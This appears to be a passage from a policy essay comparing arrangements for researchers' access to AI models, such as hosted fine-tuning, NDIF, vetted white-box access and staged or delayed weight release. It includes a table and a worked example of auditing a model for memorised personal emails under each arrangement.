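Tinker, the hosted fine-tuning service run by Thinking Machines, gives users unusual control by letting them write their own training procedure and loss function. To support this, it returns the log-probability of each token in the text they supply, so they can also score a chosen passage. They can't read or change the model's internal states. Thinking Machines claims that this kind of service captures most of the benefits of openness. That seems fair for adapting a model to a task, but not for finding out how the model works.

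Shared infrastructure lets researchers experiment on very large models without a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US government-funded project led by Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal states to read or change, and NDIF runs it on its own machines and returns the results. NDIF needs the weights, so it can't run a closed model unless the developer provides them.

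With vetted white-box access, a developer lets selected researchers examine a model's weights or internal states under controlled conditions. Thinking Machines recommends this and compares it to crash-testing cars. How useful the access is depends on the agreement. The developer could leave out the base model or reserve the right to approve papers before publication. It might also choose researchers who are unlikely to criticise it.

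Staged release combines several kinds of access over time. A developer might start with API access for a small group, open the API to the public, add hosted fine-tuning and finally publish the weights. Anthropic used an early stage in Project Glasswing, which gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences. Thinking Machines wants each step to depend on evidence from the last one. It hasn't yet explained what evidence would be enough, and it says the process needn't end in publication, so researchers can't count on getting the weights.

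Finally, a company can publish a model after a newer one has replaced it. Elon Musk's xAI did something similar with Grok-1, publishing its base model in March 2024, five months after pretraining ended. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. It suggests letting these companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they release capable open-weight versions on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would make releases more predictable, but an "open-weight version" could be a separate model, as gpt-oss was, in which case researchers still couldn't examine the product that people had used.

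In the table, "if included" means that the developer decides.

| Arrangement | Full probabilities | Internal states | Fine-tuning | Base model | Fixed version | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | For supplied text, on Tinker | No | Yes | If included | While the provider offers it | Subject to the provider's terms |
| NDIF | Yes | Yes | Limited | If its weights are available | Yes, if the weights are public | Yes |
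| Vetted white-box access | If included | If included | If included | If included | While the agreement lasts | May need approval |
| Restricted download | Yes | Yes | Yes | If included | Yes | Results usually, modified weights no |
| Staged release | Only at later stages | Only at later stages | Only at later stages | If included | Not until the weights are public | Depends on the stage |
| Delayed release | Yes, after the delay | Yes, after the delay | Yes, after the delay | If included | Yes | Yes, within the licence |
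| Full publication with base weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the licence |

### One audit under each arrangement

Suppose a developer has just finished a model, and a group of researchers wants to know whether it memorised personal emails. They have 10,000 passages that may have been in the training data and a similar set written after training ended. They plan to score every passage under the base model, using the newer set as a baseline, and then repeat the test on the assistant before and after fine-tuning it. They also want to publish enough detail for others to check the results.

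With an ordinary text-only API, the audit fails at the first step because the researchers would see only the passages that the assistant recites readily. A passage with a probability of one in a million would need about 3 million replies, so all 10,000 passages would need 30 billion. At 50 tokens per reply and $10 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $15 million. With the weights, the researchers could score all 10,000 passages by running about a million tokens through the model.

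On a service like Tinker, the researchers could score the passages and run the fine-tuning test. But if the provider offered only the assistant model, they couldn't measure how much post-training had suppressed. The provider's rules might also forbid attempts to extract personal data. Other researchers could repeat the audit only while the service kept that version of the model.

NDIF would suit the scoring well, since many groups could run the same test on the same weights at little cost. But a new model wouldn't be available there until its developer published the weights or shared them with NDIF. Even then, the researchers might have to fine-tune it elsewhere.

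Vetted white-box access could allow the most complete audit of a closed model. The developer could provide both versions and search its training data for each passage, so researchers would know whether the model had seen it without needing access to the rest of the data. The audit would not be good public evidence if the developer could block an embarrassing result, or if nobody outside the agreement could repeat the work.

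With a restricted download, the researchers could run every test on their own machines if they could afford the hardware and the developer included the base model. Another approved group could repeat the audit on the same files. But the researchers couldn't share the fine-tuned model that recited the emails, and each group with a copy would add to the risk of a leak.

Staged release would let the developer act on what the researchers found. If they extracted many emails during the API stage, the developer could delay publishing the weights. But finding none would be weak evidence that publication was safe, so the developer would need to give the researchers access to the weights before publishing them.

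If the company published the model, including its base weights, a year after launch, the researchers could run the full audit on the real product. They could learn a lot about memorisation, but too late to protect anyone whose emails the product had revealed during that year.

If the developer published the base and post-trained weights immediately, anyone could run the audit and check its results, except for the search of the training data, which would require the developer to publish the data too. Anyone could also extract the emails. If the researchers then found that the model had memorised thousands of them, the developer could remove them from its next model but not from copies already downloaded. To avoid this, the developer could let the researchers test both versions and wait for their results before publishing the weights.
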